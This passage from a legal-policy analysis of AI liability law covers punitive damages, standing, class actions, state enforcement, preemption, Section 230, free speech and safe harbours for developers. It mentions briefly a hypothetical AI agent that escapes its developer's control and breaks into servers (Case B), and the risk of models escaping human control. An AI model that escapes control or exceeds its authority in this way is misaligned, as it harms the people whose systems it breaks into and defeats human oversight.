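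*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even more serious obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case. The jury may consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was, but when it counts potential harm to justify a larger award, it may count only harm to the plaintiff. None of the harm in Weil's calculation has happened, and almost all of it would fall on people outside the case.

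The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages although the actual loss was only $19,000. The defendant had tried to cheat the plaintiff out of oil and gas royalties that could have been worth millions, so the potential loss was the plaintiff's own. If an escaped agent nearly destroyed a company's servers, the company could use the same argument for its own potential loss, but not for losses that others might have suffered.

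A statute could slightly improve the odds that courts uphold a large punitive award. If it set large civil penalties for exposing the public to catastrophic risk, judges would have a higher figure to compare with the award, and developers would have fair warning. A huge award against a careful developer would still be hard to justify, because the Supreme Court gives the most weight to how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was.

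The legislature would have more freedom if the government collected the penalty itself. The rule in *Philip Morris* protects defendants from juries that punish them for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, whereas a government sues on behalf of the public. The constitution also forbids excessive fines, but a fine is excessive only if it is grossly disproportionate to the seriousness of the offence. A state could argue that exposing millions of people to a catastrophe is a very serious offence even if only one person was hurt. The state would have to define that offence in advance and say what a developer must do to avoid committing it.

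## Dispersed harms, foreign defendants, slow courts and overconfident developers

A private plaintiff usually has to show an injury, and some harms from AI are spread so thinly across a population that nobody has an injury worth suing over. A state can fine a developer for endangering the public without showing that the state itself was injured.

### Harms to everyone at once

Suppose a political group uses a model to flood a state with invented news about a candidate. The election is slightly worse for every voter, but no one has a medical bill or a damaged computer, so a negligence claim fails because no one has suffered the kind of damage it requires. A legislature can create a new right to sue, but in federal court the Constitution limits who may use it. The plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete and personal injury that the defendant probably caused and a court can remedy.

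The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had flagged thousands of law-abiding people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, who brought a class action for 8,185 people. The jury awarded each of them about $984 in fixed damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue over the inaccuracy. It compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

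Congress can let people sue over a real harm that courts used to ignore, but it can't turn a harmless violation into an injury. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. Federal law already allows $500 for each unlawful robocall, and some of the people who were called sued the political consultant behind the calls and the phone companies, but not the developer of the voice software. A voter who lived in the state but received no call would probably lack standing.

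State legislatures have more freedom, because these limits bind only federal courts. A state could let any resident sue in its own courts over election deepfakes. If the developer moved the case to federal court, a judge who found no standing would have to send it back. But in 2004, Californians voted to restrict private suits under the state's unfair competition statute to plaintiffs who have lost money or property. The advocacy groups that sued five developers in November 2026 rely on that statute, so they have to show such a loss. California's highest court has let an organisation do this by showing that it spent resources, apart from the cost of suing, on responding to the unlawful practice.

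### Injuries too small to sue over

If a faulty AI agent overcharges two million customers by $5 each, they lose $10 million together, but none will hire a lawyer over $5. A class action lets one customer sue on behalf of all of them. A statute can also set a minimum award, such as $100 a person ($200 million in total), so customers don't have to prove what each one lost.

Fixed awards can easily become too large. Illinois allows $1,000 or more for each violation of its biometric privacy statute. After the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that every fingerprint scan was a separate violation, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers over $17 billion. The legislature then limited each person to one award. An AI statute should specify from the start how awards add up, perhaps with a cap on the total that rises with the size of the company.

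A class action also needs a question with the same answer for every member of the class. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together for discrimination because they had not shown that they shared such a question. A federal suit filed against OpenAI in October 2026 claims that the company collected children's data without consent, which may have one answer for the whole class. Another proposed class action concerns sexual deepfakes of women generated by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. A federal judge in California declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Case C is a poor fit for a class action because a court would have to decide separately for each user whether months of conversation worsened their depression.

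Users may also have signed away the right to bring a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The contract required customers to bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator. California's courts had refused to enforce such terms, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state rule. Only Congress could therefore fully restore class actions for chatbot users. The problem doesn't affect people who have signed nothing, such as the patient in Case A.

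### Suits by attorneys general

A state attorney general can avoid most of these obstacles. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa added a claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

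To prove deception, a state generally has to show that the company's statements were misleading, not that they caused a particular suicide. The state can seek a penalty for each violation without bringing a class action, and an arbitration clause in a user's contract doesn't bind it. These cases may also be easier to keep in state court. The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that defendants cannot use a federal statute on mass lawsuits to move a case to federal court when a state is the only plaintiff.

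The best remedy for damage to elections or public information is probably a statute that lets attorneys general seek penalties and court orders. The legislature would have to define the wrong precisely, because a deception claim is hard to bring against a developer that never promised anything about elections. Attorneys general have small staffs and political loyalties, and may not pursue a developer whose model helped their own party.

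American environmental statutes let private citizens sue to enforce them in case officials fail to act. According to Fortune (2026), the citizen must notify the government first, the government can largely take over by pursuing the case itself, and any fines go to the US Treasury. The citizen also needs standing, usually from living near the pollution, and few people can show a similar connection to harm to public debate. Companies and law firms have campaigned to restrict citizen suits, and gained federal support in the summer of 2026.

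### Defendants beyond a court's reach

A family abroad can sue an American developer where it is based. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after conversations with ChatGPT, and his family is suing OpenAI in San Francisco (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). OpenAI has assets there that could pay the family if it wins. An American injured by a foreign developer's model may have no convenient court to sue in and no assets to collect from.

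A court first needs jurisdiction over the defendant. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's machine severed four of a New Jersey worker's fingers. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor, and the US Supreme Court held that the worker could not sue it in New Jersey because it had not directed its business there. A foreign developer that sells subscriptions to people in New Jersey probably has directed its business there. One that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download has a much better argument that it has not.

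Legislatures can widen courts' jurisdiction. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowly rejected a due process challenge to a Pennsylvania law that makes companies accept the jurisdiction of the state's courts when they register to do business there. In *Fuld v. PLO* (2025), it held that the Constitution gives Congress more room to extend federal courts' jurisdiction than it gives states to extend that of their own courts. Congress could therefore require foreign developers that serve American users to appoint a local agent and accept being sued in US courts.

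A plaintiff who wins a judgment against a foreign developer still has to collect the money. Weil points out that this may be difficult if the developer has few assets in the country where people were hurt. Courts elsewhere decide under their own law whether to enforce an American award, and many refuse to enforce punitive damages. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. Such a treaty works only if the developer's home country joins, and a country that wants to attract AI companies may prefer not to. Weil also warns that strict liability rules in one country could push development to another.

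A statute can instead make someone local liable. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This works well for physical goods such as toasters, because someone has to import them. But a user can download a model directly from a foreign server, with no importer involved. The legislature would then have to require the developer to appoint a local representative that holds insurance or posts a bond. Otherwise, the developer could appoint a shell company with no assets.

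The companies that host models for download, or run them for customers, are easier to reach. A host can't safely test every model it receives, so making it pay for all the harm those models cause would probably end free hosting. A more reasonable law would require hosts to verify who published each powerful model and to remove a model after a credible warning, and would make them pay damages only if they failed to do so. This would discourage anonymous releases on the main platforms, but people could still spread a model through file-sharing networks, where there may be no publisher or host to sue.

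### Governments as defendants

Governments are generally immune from suit unless they consent. The US government has consented to many negligence claims, but not to claims over policy judgments that the law leaves to officials. Its consent doesn't cover strict liability either, as the Supreme Court held in a 1972 case about damage from military planes' sonic booms. If a federal agency ran the agent in Case B, a statute making AI developers strictly liable would therefore not apply to it unless Congress said so. A private developer may share some of this protection when it builds a system to the government's specifications. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created such a defence for makers of military equipment.

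Foreign governments have even wider protection. In 2017, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by an American who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The law allows suits over some injuries that foreign governments cause in the United States, but the court held that the entire wrong must happen there, and Ethiopia had acted partly from abroad. A victim of a foreign government's AI agent would face the same problem. Congress could add an exception for cyberattacks, though other countries might respond by allowing suits over American cyberattacks.

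Compensating victims would be valuable even if it didn't change how officials behave. Weil doubts that it would change much, because officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones, and taxpayers pay the damages. This matters more if governments take over the leading laboratories. Weil suggests "law-following AI", systems designed to obey the law whatever their operators want, as one way to constrain officials directly.

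### Years between injury and judgment

The first wave of chatbot cases gives some idea of the pace.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google over her son's death |
| May 2025 | A trial judge lets most of her suit proceed |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Google and Character.AI agree to settle with Garcia and four other families |
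| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT; a judge coordinates *Raine* with similar suits |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |
| December 2026 | 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI are pending in San Francisco |

Garcia's case took 15 months to settle and left one trial judge's opinion, which binds no other court. *Raine* has already lasted as long, and the parties in the coordinated suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, are still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Suits by states can be slow too. Many states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users, and the settlement came in August 2026.

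Delay weakens deterrence even if the plaintiff eventually wins. If a start-up's investors expect a return of 20 per cent a year, an award of $100 million payable in five years is worth about $40 million today. A legislature can correct for this by adding interest from the date of the injury, at a rate close to what such companies pay for capital. But Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a ruinous award may use the years before judgment to gamble on riskier projects, and interest would only increase what it owes.

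Some of the delay comes from legal questions that a statute could answer in a sentence, such as whether software is a product. For other questions, the legislature could allow an early appeal, so that the answer binds later cases even if the first one settles. It could also restrict secret settlements, as Florida has done since 1990 by refusing to enforce agreements that conceal a public hazard. But developers may pay less to settle if the settlement can't be confidential, and published terms don't set a precedent.

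Van der Merwe and colleagues note that slow courts can also encourage care, because companies want to avoid years of litigation. This incentive is weaker for developers who expect to be sued even if they are careful.

### Suing over a risk

Damages cannot undo an irreversible harm, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to award them. A plaintiff could instead ask beforehand for an injunction, an order to stop or change the dangerous activity. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *TransUnion* that someone facing future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Exposure to a risk is not generally enough to recover damages in federal court.

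In 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked a federal court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures. OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint for lack of standing in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), but let Hunt amend most of the claims. Hunt had listed things that AI "could" or "may" do to the state's jobs, culture and elections, but had not shown a personal and imminent injury. The judge added that other companies would still offer similar systems in Hawaii, so an order against OpenAI might not reduce the danger.

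The judge also quoted a California court's 2024 dismissal of a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. That court had told the plaintiffs "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked again for an injunction that October (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025)).

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* are also sceptical of suits to prevent an AI catastrophe. A more optimistic blog post, *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, proposes building a case on deaths that chatbots have already contributed to. Its author, who is not a lawyer, recognises that the main difficulty is proving future harm, since under American law it is much easier to stop people from repeating conduct that has killed than to stop conduct that might. A chatbot's role in a suicide is weak evidence that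 a different model will escape human control.

A statute could make such a suit more likely to succeed. When Congress gives plaintiffs a procedural right, courts relax the requirements that the harm be immediate and that a court order be likely to prevent it. The judge in *Hunt* distinguished an earlier case in which the plaintiffs had such a right. Congress could create a right to an independent safety assessment before a developer releases certain models, though a plaintiff would still need a concrete interest of their own. A state could avoid that requirement by authorising its attorney general to seek an injunction in state court whenever a developer creates a substantial risk of catastrophe.

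The judge would then have to estimate the risk of a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Weil's case for liability rests partly on the advantage of judging after a failure, when there is more evidence, and an injunction loses that advantage. The court would in effect be a regulator, but without technical staff and only when someone sued. Outsiders might not know there was anything to sue over if the model was kept inside a laboratory. A duty to notify a public body before training or using such models would help, but a legislature that imposed this duty might as well let that body issue the order.

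### The most optimistic developer

Liability influences a developer only through the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose five developers each have a model whose true chance of causing a catastrophe, if released, is 1 per cent. Each would earn $30 million from a release and would owe $5 billion if a catastrophe followed. The expected liability is $50 million, so none of them should release.

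Their estimates of the chance, however, are 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. The average is correct, but the first developer expects to pay only $20 million, so it goes ahead with the release. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

More developers make the problem worse. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to release, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with twenty. Real developers share research and staff, so their mistakes are not independent. The chance of at least one such release is therefore lower than these figures, but the chance that all the developers underestimate the risk at once is higher than if their mistakes were independent.

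Doubling the damages would stop the first developer, since it would then expect to pay $40 million. It would also stop a developer whose model really carried a 0.4 per cent risk, even though that release would earn $30 million and cause $20 million of expected harm. Raising damages by any multiple would not deter a developer that puts the risk at zero.

Compulsory insurance replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's, which is an improvement if insurers are more cautious. But insurers compete for customers, and the one that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest premium. A legislature would need to set minimum standards for insurers' assessments or make several insurers share each policy.

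Negligence law judges developers by what a reasonable company would have believed, so sincere optimism is no defence. That helps victims after an accident, but it does little to deter a developer that expects no accident and therefore no trial. A penalty for skipping a required test can deter even the most optimistic developer if an inspector can impose it before any harm occurs, because the developer can see that it will be caught. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore favour compulsory precautions for every developer of sufficiently powerful models, whatever it thinks of the danger. The regulator can misjudge the risk too, but a developer that is more optimistic than its rivals must still meet the same requirement.

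### Weil's list

Weil has published a list of problems that liability handles badly.

| Problem | Why liability is weak | Alternative Weil mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety research | Competitors benefit from it without paying | Prizes, subsidies and philanthropy |
| Races in which the winner takes all | The resulting pressure goes beyond the harm a court can charge for | None specified |
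| Misinformation and election interference | They seldom give anyone a claim | Other policies, if AI raises new issues |
| Publications that help rivals catch up | The chain from publication to injury is too long | None specified |
| Catastrophes without smaller accidents first | No court could collect the full damages | None specified |
| Developers abroad | Judgments are hard to enforce | Treaties |
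| Governments | They have immunity and respond to politics | Law-following AI |

Safety research belongs on the list because liability rewards a developer for making its own model safer, but not for helping other developers do the same. If a new technique costs $50 million to develop and saves each of five developers $20 million in expected damages, it is worth $100 million to the group. None of them will pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish it. A subsidy of a little over $30 million would make it worthwhile for one of them to develop it.

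Other publications can make AI less safe. In Weil's example, Meta's open-weight release leads OpenAI to take less care. A detailed account of how a laboratory trained its model could have the same effect. To slow the race, a legislature would have to restrict particular disclosures in advance. Such a rule would be difficult to write without suppressing safety research, because a paper that explains how to control a model often also explains how to build a better one.

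## Federal preemption, immunity and free speech

Federal law can defeat even a well-drafted state AI liability statute. Congress can preempt it. Section 230, a federal statute, may already protect developers from some suits, and the First Amendment may protect some of their models' output. Congress can lift its own preemption and amend Section 230, but it can't remove First Amendment protection. A state legislature can't remove any of these barriers.

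### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can write an express preemption clause, which bars states from making or enforcing certain kinds of law. Even without such a clause, courts won't apply a state law if a company can't obey both the state law and federal law, or if the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Lawyers call this implied preemption.

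A negligence suit applies state law, so a federal preemption clause can block it, and whether it does may depend on a single word in the clause. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during his heart procedure. A federal statute barred states from imposing their own safety "requirement" on medical devices. The US Supreme Court held that the duty of care in negligence law is such a requirement, and the suit failed because federal regulators had approved the device.

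*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) concerned a woman who fell overboard and was killed by a boat's propeller. A federal statute barred any state "law or regulation" on boat equipment, and the Supreme Court read those words as covering statutes and regulations but not ordinary tort claims. It relied partly on the statute's savings clause, which said that complying with federal boat standards did not relieve anyone of liability at common law, the law that judges make.

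A savings clause does not always prevent preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a car without an airbag even though the statute preserved common-law liability. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have removed that choice.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that a ban on "regulating" AI would reach common-law and product liability claims and so block wrongful death suits. *Sprietsma* suggests that courts might not always agree, but a plaintiff would have to litigate that first. A clear savings clause avoids most of that risk.

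### The federal drafts of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) explains that "development" covered whatever a developer did before deploying the model, and that the draft did not displace laws of general applicability.

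Ordinary negligence suits would therefore have survived, but a state statute written for the escaped agent (Case B) might not have. If "deployment" means supplying a model to others, everything a developer does with a purely internal model happens before deployment.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

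Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing of how developers manage those risks, and reporting of safety incidents to governments. The section has no expiry date. It would exempt generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, laws protecting minors from AI harms, and rules for deployers and users.

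Most of the liability reforms that states have considered would probably survive this clause. Strict liability for what a model does, as in the Rhode Island bills, targets developers and so falls outside the savings clause for general laws. But it doesn't require developers to disclose, audit or report anything, so it shouldn't need that exemption. Ramakrishnan's proposal to award extra damages against developers that hadn't hired outside investigators is more vulnerable, at least for catastrophic risks, because it would pressure them to obtain an audit. A duty to notify the victims of an attack would probably survive, since the clause on incident reporting covers only reports to governments.

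The sponsors aimed the clause at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute, SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Without those statutes, plaintiffs would lose possible evidence of negligence, such as a violation of a state reporting duty. The loss might be small, because the federal bill would also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

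Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, is more favorable to tort law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) quotes a savings clause for any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Some provisions would displace conflicting state laws, while others would let states give greater protection. The draft would also create federal negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* notes that the draft would let private plaintiffs sue.

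The third proposal comes from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the proposal would create a duty of care to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block some releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text at the time. A federal duty of care could help plaintiffs by giving state courts a standard to apply in negligence cases. But it could leave them worse off if only the government could enforce the duty and Congress displaced state claims about the same conduct.

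| Proposal | State law it would displace | Ordinary negligence claims | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump America AI Act (March 2026) | Laws that conflict with some of its provisions | Expressly saved | Released as a discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating development, for three years | Saved | Frontier provisions reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers in three areas | Saved | Sent to committee; sponsor rewriting it |
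| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Unknown | No text published; talks stalled |

The Senate talks were "at a standstill" by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to committee in July.

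The House will have a Democratic majority from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the text still to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would use "floor preemption", which lets state laws that are more protective than the federal law remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains.

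It can be hard to tell which liability law is more protective. Rhode Island's 2026 bill, for example, would spare plaintiffs from proving carelessness but give developers a complete defence whenever a model performed as well as a human. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that a president who favours light regulation could veto any new federal statute.

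### The White House's position

The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't displace a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

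In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast.

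Yet the administration also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, both hold this position. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

These positions are compatible only if the administration distinguishes general tort law from state statutes written for AI, because nearly all the liability that Bessent and Sacks rely on comes from state law. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 partly makes this distinction, but it also recommends barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. If "penalise" included awarding damages, the patient in the hospital attack (Case A) would have no claim against the developer.

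### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but not the forum. The statute also overrides inconsistent state law.

A service loses this protection for content that it was responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing website required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the site's use of those questions, but did protect it from liability for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

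A chatbot's reply is hard to describe as someone else's content. Neither the user who supplies the prompt nor the millions of people whose text the model learned from wrote the reply. The statute's two main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Developers have a better argument where a chatbot merely quotes a web page, because courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other sites.

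Developers have differed on whether to use Section 230 as a defence. OpenAI pleaded it in *Raine*, but Character.AI did not raise it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. The defence is least likely to help a developer in Case B, where the claim concerns a break-in rather than anything the developer published.

Section 230 may be a bigger obstacle to suing the websites that host open-weight models, because a host distributes files that someone else made. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally protected even services that ignored warnings about harmful material. A state statute that made hosts liable for failing to remove a dangerous model might therefore be unenforceable, in which case Congress would have to act instead.

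In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to withdraw Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December. The bill's wording was broad enough that a social network might have lost protection for a user's post because an AI tool had helped to write it. Blackburn's draft would repeal the whole of Section 230 two years after enactment, which would also expose forums to suits over what people write without AI.

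Congress could settle the main question in one sentence, by providing that a developer is responsible for creating what its model generates.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech from the government. It applies to private tort suits because the court that orders someone to pay damages for speaking is part of the government. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued over the suicide of their son, who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. A California appeals court dismissed the case because the songs were neither intended nor likely to bring about listeners' imminent suicide.

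Courts do not always give words this protection. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station because the First Amendment doesn't excuse carelessness merely because it takes the form of words. This precedent binds the trial court in the ChatGPT cases, though OpenAI can argue that a conversation is more like a song than a contest.

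A court has to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech before applying these precedents to it. Developers argue that they shape their models' replies much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and that users have a right to receive information regardless of who or what produced it. Plaintiffs reply that no human chose the words or meant anything by them.

In *Garcia*, the trial judge wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. Character.AI had compared its app to films and video games, but she found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The settlement ended the case before the court decided whether the output was speech.

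Higher courts are unlikely to hold that a model's output never has First Amendment protection, because a state could then punish a developer whose chatbot criticised the governor. Users' rights are a strong enough basis for protecting that criticism, even if it is nobody's speech.

Neither Congress nor a state can override this limit by statute, but they can write statutes that are less exposed to it. A duty to check users' ages or limit the length of sessions is less exposed than a ban on discussing suicide, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes. Such a ban would also stop the chatbot from helping someone in distress. A rule requiring the safeguard that the plaintiffs in *Raine* allege OpenAI removed, which ended conversations about suicidal plans, would fall between the two. If a court treated that rule as a restriction on content, it would ask whether the rule was narrowly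 designed to serve a compelling purpose. Preventing children's suicides is clearly compelling, so the argument would be about how many harmless conversations the rule would end.

In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide on free speech grounds, but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, even where the assistance consists of words. A statute for Case C would therefore be safer from a free speech challenge if it made developers liable for specific help with self-harm. Liability for general encouragement would be harder to defend, although encouragement over several months may do just as much harm.

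The First Amendment should matter less in the other two cases. Breaking into a server is conduct, so the First Amendment gives the developer in Case B little help. In the hospital attack, the developer might argue that it had only supplied information. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), which concerned a manual for contract killers. But the publisher in that case had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help murderers, and a developer would not make such a concession.

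### Shielding certified developers

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability in return for safer behaviour. A statute that gives protection on stated conditions creates a safe harbour.

The policy analyst Dean Ball set out the most developed version in Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but not from civil rights or consumer protection law. Several bodies would compete, to allow different approaches. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that certification should cover a company's practices as a whole because individual models change too often.

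The shield would defeat the patient's claim in Case A if the developer was certified, but it would not affect Case B, where no user misused anything. Its effect on Case C would depend on the definition of misuse. OpenAI has described Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT as misuse, so a statute should specify whether misuse includes cases where users harm only themselves.

A safe harbour gives developers and insurers a more predictable standard than a jury's idea of reasonable care. It can also lead developers to accept checks that no law requires, but only if they expect to be held liable without it.

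A legislature that wants developers to seek certification has a reason to strengthen victims' claims first. Suppose misuse of a developer's models causes $100 million of harm a year, of which victims can prove $5 million. Certification would cost the developer $20 million a year and reduce the harm to $60 million. The developer wouldn't apply for certification, because it would spend $20 million to avoid $5 million in liability. If easier proof of causation let victims recover $30 million, it would apply.

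In the same example, once the developer is certified, victims bear the remaining $60 million themselves. The developer also loses its reason to do more than the certifier demands. Suppose a new filter costing $3 million would prevent another $20 million of harm. An unprotected developer that pays for 30 per cent of the harm would avoid $6 million in liability by buying it. A certified developer would save nothing, so it would wait until the standard required the filter. Certifiers that compete for customers may be slow to raise their standards, much as credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis gave generous ratings to the banks that paid them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government noticing a lax certifier in time.

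From 1996, Michigan generally barred people injured by a drug from suing its manufacturer if federal regulators had approved the drug. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks, Michigan courts dismissed patients' claims, while patients elsewhere shared a $4.85 billion settlement. The state repealed the law in 2023. Federal drug regulators have far more experience than any AI certifier would, so a similar shield for certified AI could pose a serious risk of leaving victims uncompensated.

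### The bills that would limit liability

According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have protected developers from liability if they complied with third-party standards, even standards with no basis in statute. That year the state instead enacted SB 53, which has no liability shield.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that govern the model's behaviour and a description of how it tested the model, and keep this documentation up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. The argument for it is that a doctor who knows a system's weaknesses can check its answers. But if the doctor reasonably relied on a wrong answer and the developer was merely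 careless, the patient would have no one to sue. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would have gone much further by protecting frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety protocol and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. That spring, the legislature passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits.

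The thresholds in Illinois's SB 3444 are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would impose strict liability for the same kind of disaster. Under SB 3444, a careless developer could have owed damages to one patient after a hospital attack but nothing to the families of 100 people who died in a larger one. Even if a developer can't pay for the largest disasters, as the bill's supporters could argue, the prospect of losing all its assets still gives it some reason to take care. A published protocol that nobody has to approve is a poor replacement for that incentive.

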